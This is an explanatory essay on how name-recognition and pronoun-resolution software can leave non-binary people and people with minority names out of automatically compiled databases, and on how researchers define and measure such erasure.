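# Digital erasure: how automated systems that fail on names and pronouns can remove groups from the record

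## How does software compile records of people, and where can someone drop out?

Digital erasure means omitting or obscuring a group of people, or something that belongs to the group, in digital records where it should appear. Researchers disagree about which omissions count as erasure. Automated erasure begins with ordinary software that finds people in text, or matches them between files, but works less well for some names or pronouns than for others. The people it misses can then be absent from a database, a search result or an official count, even though nobody decided to leave them out.

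Many of these records are knowledge bases, which are structured stores of facts about people and things that software often compiles from text. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that the public ones hold millions of entries and that all major search engines use one in the background. This lets a search for Bob Dylan's protest songs return a list of songs and not only links to web pages. Researchers also use the same tools to count people. *Radar de Parité* (2023) describes a system that finds the people in French-language news stories to measure the representation of women and men. Anyone the software fails to find is missing from that measurement too.

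JRC-Names, a list of people and organisations that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compiles from online news, is a well-documented example of such a record. Steinberger, Pouliquen and colleagues explain in *JRC-Names* (2013) that the monitoring system behind the list gathered about 100,000 articles a day and picked out roughly 1,000 new names. By March 2016 the public list had grown to 307,000 entries, according to the Joint Research Centre's page on *JRC-Names*.

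Suppose a glaciologist named River Lindqvist uses the pronouns xe and xem. These are neopronouns, newer third-person singular pronouns that some people use instead of he, she or they. A newspaper reports that River Lindqvist has won a prize and adds that "xe has studied the ice sheet since 2009".

### From article to entry

Software starts by splitting the article into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Common words usually get their own token, while rare words are often broken into pieces. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) found that the vocabulary of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, contains "he" and "she" but neither "xe" nor "ze". This step doesn't remove anyone from the record, but the model represents River's pronoun less well, so later stages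 have less information about it.

Next, the software looks for names in the text and labels each one as a person, a place, an organisation and so on. This step is called named entity recognition. The JRC system uses hand-written rules to search for capitalised words next to phrases such as "president", "tennis player" or "57-year-old". Other systems learn from examples and give every token a label, one of which means "not part of a name". River's first name is also an ordinary noun, so the software has to tell from the context whether the article is about a person or a body of water. Dev and colleagues note that many non-binary people in Western countries choose names that overlap with common nouns, have unusual spellings or consist of one letter. *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration*, an earlier account of the JRC system, says that it looked for names of at least two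 parts, so it could miss people who go by a single name.

A name that the software misses here will usually stay missed, because the later stages work on what this one passes along. Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, made this point about knowledge bases in particular. Name recognition is often the first step in building one automatically, so a bias in it could spread through everything that follows. (How often systems really do miss names, and whose, is a matter of measurement.)

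The article's second sentence refers to River only as "xe". The software has to work out which names, pronouns and descriptions in a text refer to the same person, a task called coreference resolution. Unless it links "xe" to River, the database can't credit River, or anyone else, with the years of work on the ice sheet that the sentence describes. Some failures are built into the software. Cao and Daumé point out in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) that a system may accept only a fixed dictionary of pronouns as possible references to a person.

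How much an unread pronoun matters depends on the system's design. The JRC system tried to find each name only once per article, or even once per group of articles on the same event, since newspapers generally give a person's full name at least once. Failing to read a pronoun therefore did not affect that person's record. Other systems rely on pronouns. The French news system groups pronouns, names and descriptions such as "the accountant" into clusters, one per person. Yan and Khurad (2017), in *Entity linking with people entities on Wikipedia*, treated pronouns as mentions to match with a person's page, which they say earlier work on the task had never done.

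The steps described so far take place within one article. *Joint Event Detection and Entity Resolution* (2016) distinguishes them from recognising the same person across many articles, a problem that is harder to avoid in news, where new people appear all the time. Entity linking matches a mention to an existing entry in a knowledge base. Record linkage compares entries in different files, such as two government registers, to determine whether they belong to the same person.

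The JRC system uses a mechanical rule to decide whether two names belong to the same person. It converts each new name to lower-case Roman letters, standardizes common spelling differences, removes the vowels and looks for existing names with the same consonants. It then scores how similar the two names are and merges them if the score is above 0.94. Some merging is necessary, since Muammar Gaddafi alone had 413 recorded spellings in 2011. Steinberger and colleagues set the threshold high to avoid merging different people, but as a result one person may end up as two entries, each with part of the coverage. This can easily happen to someone who has changed names, because comparing spellings cannot connect a former name with an unrelated new one. A human editor could connect them, but editors spent only about an hour a day on the whole database and concentrated on the names that appeared most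 often.

The next step is the inclusion rule. The JRC's internal database held about 1.18 million people in July 2011, but the public list had only about 205,000 names. To be listed publicly, a name had to appear in at least five separate groups of news stories, pass a check by a person, or come from Wikipedia. This was sensible because the software makes mistakes (it had recorded "Red Piano" as an entity), and a mistake is less likely to recur in five different contexts. Steinberger and colleagues add that most names were mentioned only once or twice over many years and would be of little use to most users. But a rule of this kind turns a difference in how often the software finds people into a difference in whether they appear at all. It therefore affects coverage, which is the share of the people meeting a record's own criterion who appear in it.

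Finally, other people use the record, including to train more software. The Joint Research Centre suggests using its list as a source of examples to train systems to recognise names. Weikum and colleagues report that knowledge bases are widely used to train language software.

This sequence of separate steps is no longer the only way to build a knowledge base. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) lists name recognition, coreference resolution and entity linking among the traditional tasks, and says that large language models can now turn text into a finished knowledge base in one process. This leaves fewer points where one program can pass an error to the next, a weakness of the older approach that *LEC-KG* (2026) also describes. The model still has to do the same tasks, and in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025), the prompt has to tell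 it explicitly to work out what pronouns and vague phrases refer to. *LEC-KG* also raises the concern that language models favour common types of relationship and neglect rare but important ones. When a single model does all the work, it may also be harder to find out where a person was lost.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a database keeps anyone whose mentions, including pronouns, are found by the software at least five times. River Lindqvist and a colleague, Anna Berg, who uses she, have each been mentioned in the press ten times, four by name and six by pronoun. The software finds 90% of the mentions by name for each of them, but 95% of Anna's pronouns and 13% of River's. It links every pronoun it finds to the right person. The example is invented except for the two pronoun rates, which are approximately what Cao and Daumé measured on real systems. These rates measure recall,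 the share of the items a system should find that it does find.

| | Mentions in the press | Expected to be found: Anna (she) | Expected to be found: River (xe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| By pronoun | 6 | 5.7 | 0.78 |
| Total | 10 | 9.3 | about 4.4 |

Anna easily meets the minimum of five and River usually falls short, even though both were equally notable by the database's own standard and the software read their names equally well.

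These totals are averages, so River's actual total would sometimes be higher. If the software finds or misses each mention independently, River still reaches five about 42% of the time, while Anna almost always does. In practice, the misses may well be correlated. A system whose dictionary lacks "xe" will miss it all six times, so River can never total more than four and is always excluded.

The result also depends on the amount of coverage and the rule. If coverage doubles to twenty mentions each, the expected counts become 18.6 and about 8.8, so both people get in. The people a threshold wrongly excludes tend to be those who are only just notable enough, and the news covers a great many of them. A rule like the JRC's, which depends on finding full names and ignores pronouns, would treat Anna and River alike. A gap in pronoun recognition can therefore become a gap in who is recorded, depending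 on what the database counts.

### Who raised the worry, and on what evidence

Researchers distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. A system does representational harm by how it portrays, labels or omits a group, and allocational harm by denying people a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a benefit. River's absence from the database is at first a representational harm. It becomes allocational if, say, a prize committee draws its shortlist from the database.

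Cao and Daumé were among the first to spell out how software that fails on pronouns might miss information about people. In one of their scenarios, a search engine ranks a page higher when it mentions the person in the query several times. If the engine cannot recognize that neopronouns refer to that person, it will undercount the mentions, and searchers may miss pages about them. In another, a program that extracts work history from résumés assumes that a person's pronouns never change, so it might overlook jobs held by a candidate who has since transitioned. Cao and Daumé class both as erasure, and the résumé case also as an allocational harm.

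These are conditional descriptions of what could go wrong. Cao and Daumé tested coreference software itself, and they do not identify a search engine that ranks pages this way or an employer whose software lost anyone's work history.

Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI, recruited through social media and mailing lists. Respondents tried public demonstrations of name recognition and coreference resolution, along with Google Translate, and then said whether each could have undesirable outcomes for non-binary people. Sixteen said yes for name recognition, and sixteen said yes for coreference resolution.

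Many of their examples concern people missing from records. A database of famous people built automatically with name recognition might leave out those whose chosen names the software did not recognise. A ranking of researchers might count citations by looking for references to a person in running text, including pronouns, and so rank someone who uses xe/xem lower. A program that searched legal documents for discrimination against non-binary people might find too few cases because it did not connect "they" with an individual, and lawmakers might conclude that stricter policy was unnecessary. Résumé software might discard an application because it did not detect the applicant's name.

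Some of these examples seem more likely than others. The database of famous people is similar to existing resources such as JRC-Names. The citation example requires a rather unusual ranking system, since citation counts ordinarily come from reference lists, where pronouns don't matter.

The respondents saw the demonstrations make mistakes. The name-recognition tool failed to label "A Boyd" as a person. In two sentences about a soccer player called Alice Smith, the coreference tool linked "they" to the team instead of to Smith. The missing database entries and undercounted citations, however, are predictions about what would happen if someone built a larger system on these tools.

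The sample is also small and narrow. All but two respondents were white, none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx, most were researchers, software engineers or students, and only one used xe/xem. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what one can conclude, and say they mainly wanted to find out whether the survey worked. Not all respondents thought the harms were serious. About 38% of those who answered rated the allocational harm from name recognition four or five out of five, and half did so for coreference. Ten of the 19 ranked name recognition last of the three technologies for representational harm. I would not read much into percentages of so few people, but the survey is good evidence that informed members of the group can foresee specific harms, though not of how often those harms occur.

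### The feedback loop

Dev and colleagues also propose that omissions lead to further omissions. In their account, software trained on text that mostly treats gender as binary reproduces the gaps in that text. Readers take the output as fact. Writers and other language models absorb it and stereotype non-binary people or leave them out, and later software is trained on the result. They posit this cycle but do not measure it.

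The mechanism is more definite for databases. A name finder learns from text in which someone has marked the names. Marking by hand is expensive, so developers often have a program look up the words in a knowledge base and mark the ones it finds, a method called distant supervision. If River Lindqvist is not in the knowledge base, the program labels "River Lindqvist" as not a name, and the name finder learns from that label.

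Software that labels names by looking them up can miss many of them. *Towards DS-NER* (Ding, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checked such labels against correct answers. In a standard collection of news text, matching against a knowledge base left 72% of the names in the "miscellaneous" category unmarked. For other types of name, including people, lookup methods left between 15% and 55% unmarked across the collections examined.

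Li, Liu and Shi (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, tested how unmarked names in training text affect the software that learns from it. They took text in which names were well marked, deleted some of the marks at random and trained name-finding models on the result. With 10% of the marks deleted, a standard model scored 90.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of names it finds with the share of its results that are correct. With 60% deleted, it scored 63.8. Most of the drop came from training the model to treat the unmarked names as ordinary words, and little came from having fewer examples.

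The feedback loop depends on that step, but the same experiment also shows a way to counter it. Li and colleagues trained another model on only a small random sample of the unmarked phrases, so that it was seldom given a missed name as a counterexample. With 60% of the marks deleted, it still scored 87.7. Because they deleted marks at random, their results do not establish what happens when the missing marks are mainly on one group's names. The errors might concentrate on that group, or the model might learn enough from the context of other names to recognise theirs anyway.

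The labelling method also matters. Ding and colleagues found that ChatGPT left fewer names unmarked than the lookup methods but put more names in the wrong category. A developer who labels text with ChatGPT does not automatically reproduce the gaps in a knowledge base.

Whether an error grows over repeated rounds is a separate question, and Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a mathematical answer for a simplified case. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k* more. Developers then train the next model on everything so far. If training never adds more than an amount δ to the bias already in the data, the total increase in bias stays below

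(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ

however many rounds there are. With equal numbers of human and machine labels, the limit is twice δ. With nine machine labels for every human one, it is ten times δ. So a loop need not run away, provided that people keep supplying fresh labels and each model reproduces its training data faithfully.

The second condition is easy to violate. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the most likely answer will label every one a nurse. A name finder would make the same mistake with River if it always labeled an ambiguous "River" as the body of water because that meaning is more common. Their analysis assumes, however, that the supply of new pictures or sentences stays the same and only the labels change, so it does not cover cases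 where people also disappear from the text itself.

Experiments with machine-written text come closer to that. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had generated, and measured how unequally it recognised the occupations of men and women. When each generated biography began with the opening of a real one, the inequality measure rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the measure rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth, by which time the model had become much worse at a general knowledge test. Feedback can evidently worsen a bias, though not always steadily. The experiment concerned stereotypes about men and women, not the loss of people from records.

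For the loop to operate on real records, software has to miss one group more often than others, and those misses have to keep people out of a record. Developers then have to reuse that record in a way that treats a name's absence as evidence that it is not a name, and new human labels and corrections have to be too scarce to make up for it. Separate evidence supports several of these links, but none of these studies followed a group of people through the whole loop.

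Reusing an incomplete record can help to fill it. In 2018 the AI company Primer built Quicksilver, a system for finding scientists who lacked a Wikipedia article. According to Primer's account, quoted in FlowingData's *Algorithms to fix underrepresentation on Wikipedia* (2018), the company trained the system on 30,000 existing articles about scientists and then gave it the names of 200,000 authors of scientific papers. It found 40,000 people who were missing from Wikipedia but had news coverage similar to that of scientists who were in it. Primer says that volunteers used the system at three events to improve Wikipedia's coverage of women in science, and The Register (2018) reported that human editors still decided who got a page. But the system could only propose people whose coverage it had found and attributed to them, so a scientist in River's position might have been left off the list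 despite appearing in the newspapers just as often.

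## When does leaving someone out count as erasure?

If software leaves River Lindqvist out of a database of notable people, the database contains an error. Calling the error erasure adds the claim that the omission wrongs River or a group xe belongs to. Researchers have proposed several definitions of erasure, and River's omission counts as erasure under some but not others.

### From television to software

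The idea that leaving a group out can erase it comes from research on television. George Gerbner, who studied violence in American television drama, argued in 1972 that a group's appearance in fiction signifies its "social existence", while "absence means symbolic annihilation". Gerbner and his colleague Gross repeated the phrase in 1976, and *Gender and Media*, an overview of the field, quotes it from that later work.

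Two years later, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied the phrase to women and broadened its meaning in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media*. In her usage, the media symbolically annihilate a group by leaving it out or by condemning or trivialising the members who do appear. She had evidence of both. Studies from 1954 to 1975 found about two men on American television for every woman, although women made up 51% of the population and well over 40% of the labour force. On the soap opera *The Doctors*, male physicians performed the operations while female physicians mostly fetched case histories or filled out forms.

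Tuchman did not think anyone had to plan this. Television companies wanted large audiences, so they made programmes that fitted prevailing American values, which many of their planners held without noticing. But a study she cited found that public television, which depends less on profit, gave viewers much the same picture of women. She concluded that programmes pick up ideas from the surrounding society even where money matters less.

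The essay *Gender*, written this century, remarks on the "extraordinary confidence" of such early work. Confidence was easy because the benchmark was simple. Women were half the population, so one could expect them to be about half the characters. The right benchmark is much less obvious for smaller groups, and for records with rules about who belongs in them.

Much of the early research on unfair software dealt with decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished this kind of harm, which they called allocational, from representational harm, so that a group's absence could count as a harm in itself. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 works on harm from software, connects representational harm with the older idea of symbolic annihilation. It cites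 Andalibi and Garcia, who describe the experience of representational harm as "algorithmic symbolic annihilation".

### What has to go missing, and how much of it

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, define erasure in image-tagging software as a failure to apply a correct tag for a social group, or for an object or activity closely tied to the group's identity. One of their examples is a system that does not tag people in hijabs as *person*. Another has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. In a third example, a picture of suffragists marching is tagged *people*, *walking* and *street*. Those tags are accurate, but they leave out that the marchers were women and why they were marching.

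Applied to text, the definition fits River's case closely. A name finder that does not label "River Lindqvist" as a person fails in the same way as the tagger that does not recognise a person in a hijab. But Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms affect groups and not particular individuals. On their view, River's missing entry matters because it lowers the standing of everyone like xem, and any personal loss to River is a different harm.

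Shelby and colleagues extend the definition to all software. They say erasure occurs when people, attributes or artefacts associated with a group are "systematically absent or under-represented". The word "systematically" rules out a single slip. They are less clear about how large the shortfall has to be, because they also write that erasure captures the extremes of under-representation. A database that covers 80% of the eligible people who use neopronouns and 90% of everyone else under-represents the first group, but hardly to an extreme.

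They also have a related category, quality-of-service harm, for software that works worse for some groups than for others. Low recall on neopronouns is a harm of this kind even if no one is left out of a record as a result.

Dev and colleagues define erasure in terms of identities more than people. In their first sense, it is the "accidental or intentional invalidation or obscuring" of non-binary gender identities. Suppose River is non-binary, and the database includes River but describes xem as a man. The database's coverage of River is complete, but it still erases River's non-binary identity. Dev and colleagues also use the word for the spread of stereotypes about non-binary people. This recalls Tuchman's point that the media can annihilate a group even when the group appears in it.

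They differ from the others on what kind of harm erasure is. In their summary of the survey responses, they class the database of famous people as an allocational harm, whereas Katzman, Shelby and their colleagues treat erasure as representational. The two views are compatible, since one omission can do both kinds of harm, as with the prize committee's shortlist.

### Erasure as something an utterance does

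Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the philosophy of language instead. Speech act theory, which goes back to J. L. Austin, distinguishes the words a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying them, and what happens as a result. For example, a person who says the words "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and as a result someone may pass the salt.

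Corvi and colleagues analyse the output of language models in the same way. They distinguish the act, such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing, from the resulting harm, which is that the output helps to entrench a social hierarchy where some groups have more power or status than others. An output erases when it disempowers a group by making a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is. Their example is the sentence "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing", which removes one sexual orientation from the range of possible ones. Treating two different groups as basically the same or dismissing a group's particular needs would also count.

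River's missing entry fits this account badly. Corvi and colleagues do list failing to recognise individuals or groups as a pattern of erasure, but their example is an outright denial that a group exists. They also hold that an utterance has to "activate" a hierarchy before it can entrench it, which means bringing the hierarchy to the fore by mentioning it or one of its groups, at least implicitly. A database that lists Anna Berg but not River need not mention gender at all.

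Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that erasure is especially hard to identify because it often consists of a lack of representation. Their account covers particular outputs, not how often a system mentions each group or how well it performs for them. They believe the account could be adapted to these questions, but they leave that for later work.

The verdict changes once the database leads to a statement about gender. Suppose a chatbot relies on the database, and someone asks it for non-binary scientists who study ice. If it answers that there are none, it denies that a named group has members of a certain kind, which is one of the patterns on the list. A gender field that allows only two values would also make a hierarchy look simpler than it is. On this account, the missing entry is more a likely cause of later erasure than an act of erasure itself.

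### A definition with six components

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) set out what anyone has to specify before claiming that erasure has occurred. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle text.) They do not try to settle what erasure is in every setting.

They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis, such as a system's output, that ought to reflect certain base knowledge. The de-emphasis is relative to an alternative that would do less to reproduce a set of background conditions. River had ten press mentions when the database required five, so the parts of the definition could apply as follows.

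| Component | Meaning | River's case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the system allegedly erases | River, as a non-binary person |
| Object of analysis | Where the erasure shows | The published database |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that it would be wrong to reproduce | The long-standing absence of non-binary people from written records |
| Base knowledge | Information that the object of analysis ought to reflect | The articles that the software processed, with their ten mentions of River |
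| Alternative | A better version, which reproduces the background conditions less | The same database with an entry for River |
| De-emphasis | How the object of analysis falls short of the alternative | No entry, because the software missed most uses of "xe" |

Given these choices, River's omission counts as erasure. It is morally significant because of the background conditions, without which it would be an ordinary mistake.

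Where the erasure happened depends mostly on the base knowledge. Liu and colleagues explain this with automatic summaries, which should contain only what is in the original document. If an article never gives people's nationalities, a summary that omits them erases nothing. Likewise, if no newspaper ever wrote about River, the extraction software did not cause River's absence from the database. The newspapers may still have erased xem. To argue that, one would take their coverage as the object of analysis and the year's scientific prizes as the base knowledge, and ask whose prizes they reported.

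Whether an omission counts as erasure depends on what the record is supposed to cover. JRC-Names is openly a list of names from online news, so it is fair to judge it against the news. If a product's makers advertise it as a guide to the world's leading scientists, people have reason to expect more. Liu and colleagues describe a general question-answering system trained only on English text. Users who ask it about non-Western traditions may still expect it to draw on sources in other languages, so those sources can belong to its base knowledge. They add that such expectations vary with people's needs and experience. A company could therefore avoid the charge of erasure, at least formally, by claiming that its database covers less.

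Whether an omission counts as erasure does not depend on what the software can do. Liu and colleagues allow comparison with an alternative that the existing system could never produce, such as a fuller set of gender labels than its classifier has. A program whose dictionary lacks "xe" could not have counted River's mentions, but its database is still worse than one that includes River.

De-emphasis can include a lower place in a ranking or the addition of something false, as well as absence. In an example Liu and colleagues came across on social media in 2024, someone asked the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to list three female researchers in deep learning. Both lists included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Liu and colleagues argue that this mistake erased the women who could have been listed instead. They find it harder to argue that it erased Bengio's gender, since they know of no harmful pattern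 that misgendering him would repeat.

### Can a single error be erasure?

Shelby and colleagues look for a systematic pattern, as does much of the other research on language technology. Liu and colleagues think a single output can sometimes count as erasure. In one of their cases, a program summarised a news story about a white man accused of hitting a Black man with a bottle after telling him that the bar was not for Black people. The summary described the victim as white. They argue that this mistake is erasure because American media often fail to report racist attacks or misreport them, and the summary conceals another.

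They also allow the target of erasure to be one person, with no reference to any social group. In their example, an employee's contributions to meetings have routinely gone unnoticed, and the software then leaves the employee out of its summary of the next meeting.

So one error can be enough, but only where a pattern already exists. Suppose that a program misses 5% of all scientists at random, and that Anna Berg is one of them. Women are under-represented in science, and omitting Anna makes the database reproduce that slightly more, so all six components of erasure seem to be present. Yet the program misses men at the same rate, and on average its errors don't change the proportion of women in the database. If each missing woman counts as an erasure and no missing man does, a program with equal error rates for men and women will look biased.

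Liu and colleagues partly anticipate this, accepting that researchers may have to examine many outputs when one cannot show whether a system reproduces the background conditions. A database seems to be such a case. One missing entry is a reason to look for a pattern, but a gap in recall between groups is much better evidence of one.

None of the definitions requires intent. Dev and colleagues explicitly include accidental erasure, and Tuchman describes television planners who did not notice the values they were passing on. Corvi and colleagues point out that a language model has no intentions to examine, so they take the meaning of its output from how people understand it. A finding of erasure therefore does not settle whether a developer is to blame, which also depends on facts such as whether anyone had reported the problem and how hard it would have been to fix.

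### Who chooses the better alternative?

In their definition, Liu and colleagues leave "practitioners", the people who build or assess a system, to decide when leaving someone out counts as erasure, and openly acknowledge that this is a moral judgement. The decision can considerably change the size of the problem.

Suppose 10,000 people have enough press coverage to qualify for a database, and 50 of them use neopronouns. The database includes 90% of the others but only 20 of the 50. If the better alternative is a database of everyone who qualifies, 30 people who use neopronouns are missing. If the better alternative is equal coverage, the database should include 90% of the 50, or 45 people, so 25 are missing. But developers could also make coverage equal by leaving out more of the other people, which would help nobody.

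A third possibility is to match the population, as Tuchman did with women on television. If 1% of the population used neopronouns, 10,000 people would include 100 of them, and the shortfall would be 80. But only 50 are in the articles, so 50 of the missing 80 were absent before the software started, and it can account for at most 30. Since the alternative has to reflect the base knowledge, population share is the wrong test for the extraction software, though it might be a reasonable one for the press.

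To measure erasure, Schwöbel and colleagues tested how likely language models are to complete phrases such as "I live in" with the name of each country. They compared the results with each country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues question why that share is the right target, when one could equally use the countries a model's users come from. They also find it unclear whether the study measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers who live in them.

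Sometimes the better alternative is hard even to describe. Mollema, whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, observes that ChatGPT draws on Western biology and Christianity to answer questions such as "What gives life to the body?", without mentioning Akan concepts such as *sunsum*. Mollema does not propose that ChatGPT give the Akan answer by default, and what it should answer instead remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to describe an alternative as well as they can, because developers cannot work toward a vague one.

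Their definition does not require practitioners to consult the people affected. This seems like a real gap, because the alternative in River's case assumes that River would want an entry, and xe might not.

### Is the concept too broad to measure?

Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure covers much more than leaving people out. Their main example is a summary of a police shooting that reads "He then died in an officer-involved shooting", rather than stating that police officers shot and killed him. This wording erases the part the police played. A critic might object that if a choice of grammar can count as erasure, the word means little more than leaving out something that belongs there, and is too general to measure.

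They agree that nobody can observe erasure directly. They reply with a distinction from social science between a broad concept, with all the meanings people attach to it, and a narrower version for a particular setting, which is the only one researchers measure. For the database of notable people, the narrower version might be the difference in how often it includes people who use neopronouns and people who use he or she, among those whose press coverage meets the inclusion rule. A team could estimate that difference by reading a sample of the articles.

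But a narrow version may not capture everything. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing ways to measure unfairness in image tagging into five families and found that each could reveal some form of erasure. For instance, one could check which religious books a system has tags for, or test whether it still recognises a person after someone adds an assistive device to the picture. They conclude that no single approach is definitive. Similarly, a database could have equal coverage and still describe River as a man.

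Liu and colleagues examined how precisely researchers had used the term "erasure" in nine papers on language technology that define or measure it, including those by Dev and colleagues and by Corvi and colleagues. They found that some papers were vague about the background conditions, using phrases such as "existing power structures" and "harmful social hierarchies" without identifying who holds power over whom. The papers rarely described a better alternative, so Liu and colleagues often had to infer one from how the researchers took their measurements.

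Very wide base knowledge also caused problems. One team tested whether characters invented by language models reflected real human identities. It compared these characters with self-descriptions from 141 participants chosen to reflect the racial and gender diversity of the United States, so its findings hold only for that country. Liu and colleagues recommend more work on tasks with narrower base knowledge, such as translation, where researchers can compare the output with the original text. Extracting names from a fixed set of articles has the same advantage.

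The review supports the complaint about vagueness, at least for this small literature. It is weaker evidence that the six components solve the problem. Liu and colleagues drew on five of the nine papers to construct their definition, so it would be expected to fit those papers. They also report no test of whether two teams applying the definition to the same output would reach the same verdict.

The definition does exclude some omissions. Liu and colleagues examined a program's summary of a news story about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to rob tourists. The story described the thieves as southern European and some of the victims as Chilean or Chinese, but the summary left out where anyone came from. This de-emphasized their origins, but Liu and colleagues could not identify a harmful pattern that the omission would repeat, so they did not claim erasure.

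This caution is hard to apply evenly, because scholars have documented the exclusion of some groups far better than that of others. A group that everyone has overlooked may have no literature to cite as background, so someone who suspects that software is erasing it has to begin with the software's outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why so many researchers look for systematic differences across large numbers of outputs. For names and pronouns, that means comparing how often software finds those of one group with how often it finds those of another.

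## Whose names do systems fail to recognise?

Researchers usually compare how well software recognises different names by writing a sentence with a gap, filling the gap with one name after another, and counting how often the software labels the name as a person's. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from the name.

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale test of this kind in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*. They put the first names from 139 years of US baby-name records into nine short templates, such as "Charlotte is a person", and ran five widely used name finders on the resulting sentences. In most comparisons, the software missed or mislabelled more girls' names than boys'. Many of the names were common. Flair, one of the five systems, labelled Charlotte a place, although American parents gave that name to 12,940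 girls in 2018 alone. It made the same mistake with Sofia, Victoria and Madison. The most common boys' names it got wrong, Christian and Jordan, belonged to fewer children.

When the developers of spaCy, a popular free language library, updated its medium-sized model, the model's error rate on this test rose, on average twice as much for girls' names as for boys'.

Later tests have not always found women's names at a disadvantage. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on hospital notes, and all nine recognised women's names at least as well as men's. Differences by race and ethnicity have been more persistent.

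In 2020, Mishra and colleagues looked for those differences using 123 first names, about 15 for each of eight groups: Black, white, Hispanic and Muslim women and men. They put the names into sentences about three people, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", and used every combination to make 217 million sentences. The table gives the share of names that six systems recognised.

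| System | White men's names | Black women's names | Lowest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small model | 77% | 30% | Black women, 30% |
| spaCy, large model | 93% | 89% | Black men, 78% |
| Stanford CoreNLP | 97% | 79% | Black women, 79% |
| Model with ordinary word vectors | 97% | 89% | Hispanic men, 79% |
| Model with debiased word vectors | 96% | 70% | Black women, 70% |
| Character-based model (ELMo) | 91% | 89% | Muslim women, 81% |

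The 47-point gap in the first row comes from the weakest system, but the artificial sentences did not cause it. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the same names into 289 real news sentences, the small spaCy model found 64% of the white men's names and 21% of the Black women's.

Models represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers called word vectors. Developers had adjusted one set of vectors to remove stereotypes about gender and ethnicity, but the model that used it did worse on Black women's names than the same model with ordinary vectors. Removing stereotypes from a name's vector evidently does not help software recognise it as a name. ELMo's performance varied least between groups. It works from the letters in a word, so it can use the spelling of a name it has not encountered before, and it recognised the invented name "Syedtiastephen" 93% of the time.

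All these results are about names, and only indirectly about people. Researchers choose names that are mostly held by people in one group. The software treats a Black woman called Emily the same as a white woman called Emily, so the difference between two groups of people is probably smaller than the difference between the lists of names chosen to represent them.

*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested name-finding tools on the full names of members of the US Congress, placed in sentences from customer-service chats. Amazon's tool missed 23% of mentions of Asian and Pacific Islander members, 15% of mentions of Black members and 12% of mentions of members in the "white or other" group. The Asian and Pacific Islander group had only 16 people. Results were much worse for first names alone. On a list of New York children's names, Google's tool missed 56% of those associated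 with Black families and 29% of those associated with white families. Including a surname reduces errors for every group, and it seems to narrow the gap between groups but not close it.

### From missed mentions to missing people

A database doesn't need to catch every mention of a person. Suppose it includes anyone whose name the software finds at least once, and that each person appears in the news three times. If the software finds each mention with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, the chance of finding the person at least once is

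1 − (1 − *r*)³

With the small spaCy model's figures, this comes to about 99% for a white man's name and 66% for a Black woman's. Repetition reduces the gap from 47 percentage points to 33.

However, software tends to fail on the same names repeatedly, so its errors are not independent. The systems that Mehrabi and colleagues tested almost always classified the name Charlotte as a place. If a system always recognised 30% of a group's names and never recognised the other 70%, repeated mentions would not lead it to recognise any more people. If both groups' errors followed this pattern, the gap between them would stay at 47 points. The gap would be wider if only the errors on Black women's names did.

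The small spaCy model fell between these extremes. Its recall varied widely from name to name, with a standard deviation of 33 points and a minimum of zero.

Whether software misses the same names every time matters even more when the software is more accurate. The large spaCy model found 93% of white men's names and 89% of Black women's. If its errors were independent, it would find more than 99.8% of the names in each group at least once in three mentions. Any gap left in the database would therefore come almost entirely from names the software misses every time, and average recall does not show how many there are.

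### Why software misses some names

Some groups' names dominate the marked text from which most name finders learn. Mishra and colleagues searched for their 123 names in the training portion of one of the most widely used collections, which consists of Reuters news stories from 1996. The white men's names appeared 148 times, 51 of them Paul, and the Black women's names never appeared. Mehrabi and colleagues found that girls' names were also underrepresented. They made up 62% of the different names in the baby records, but only 42% of those that also occurred in the training text.

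A model can recognise names that are missing from its marked examples. The model with ordinary word vectors learned to find names using this same Reuters collection, and still recognised 89% of the Black women's names. Its vectors came from a huge amount of general web text, where those names do occur, and it could also use the rest of the sentence.

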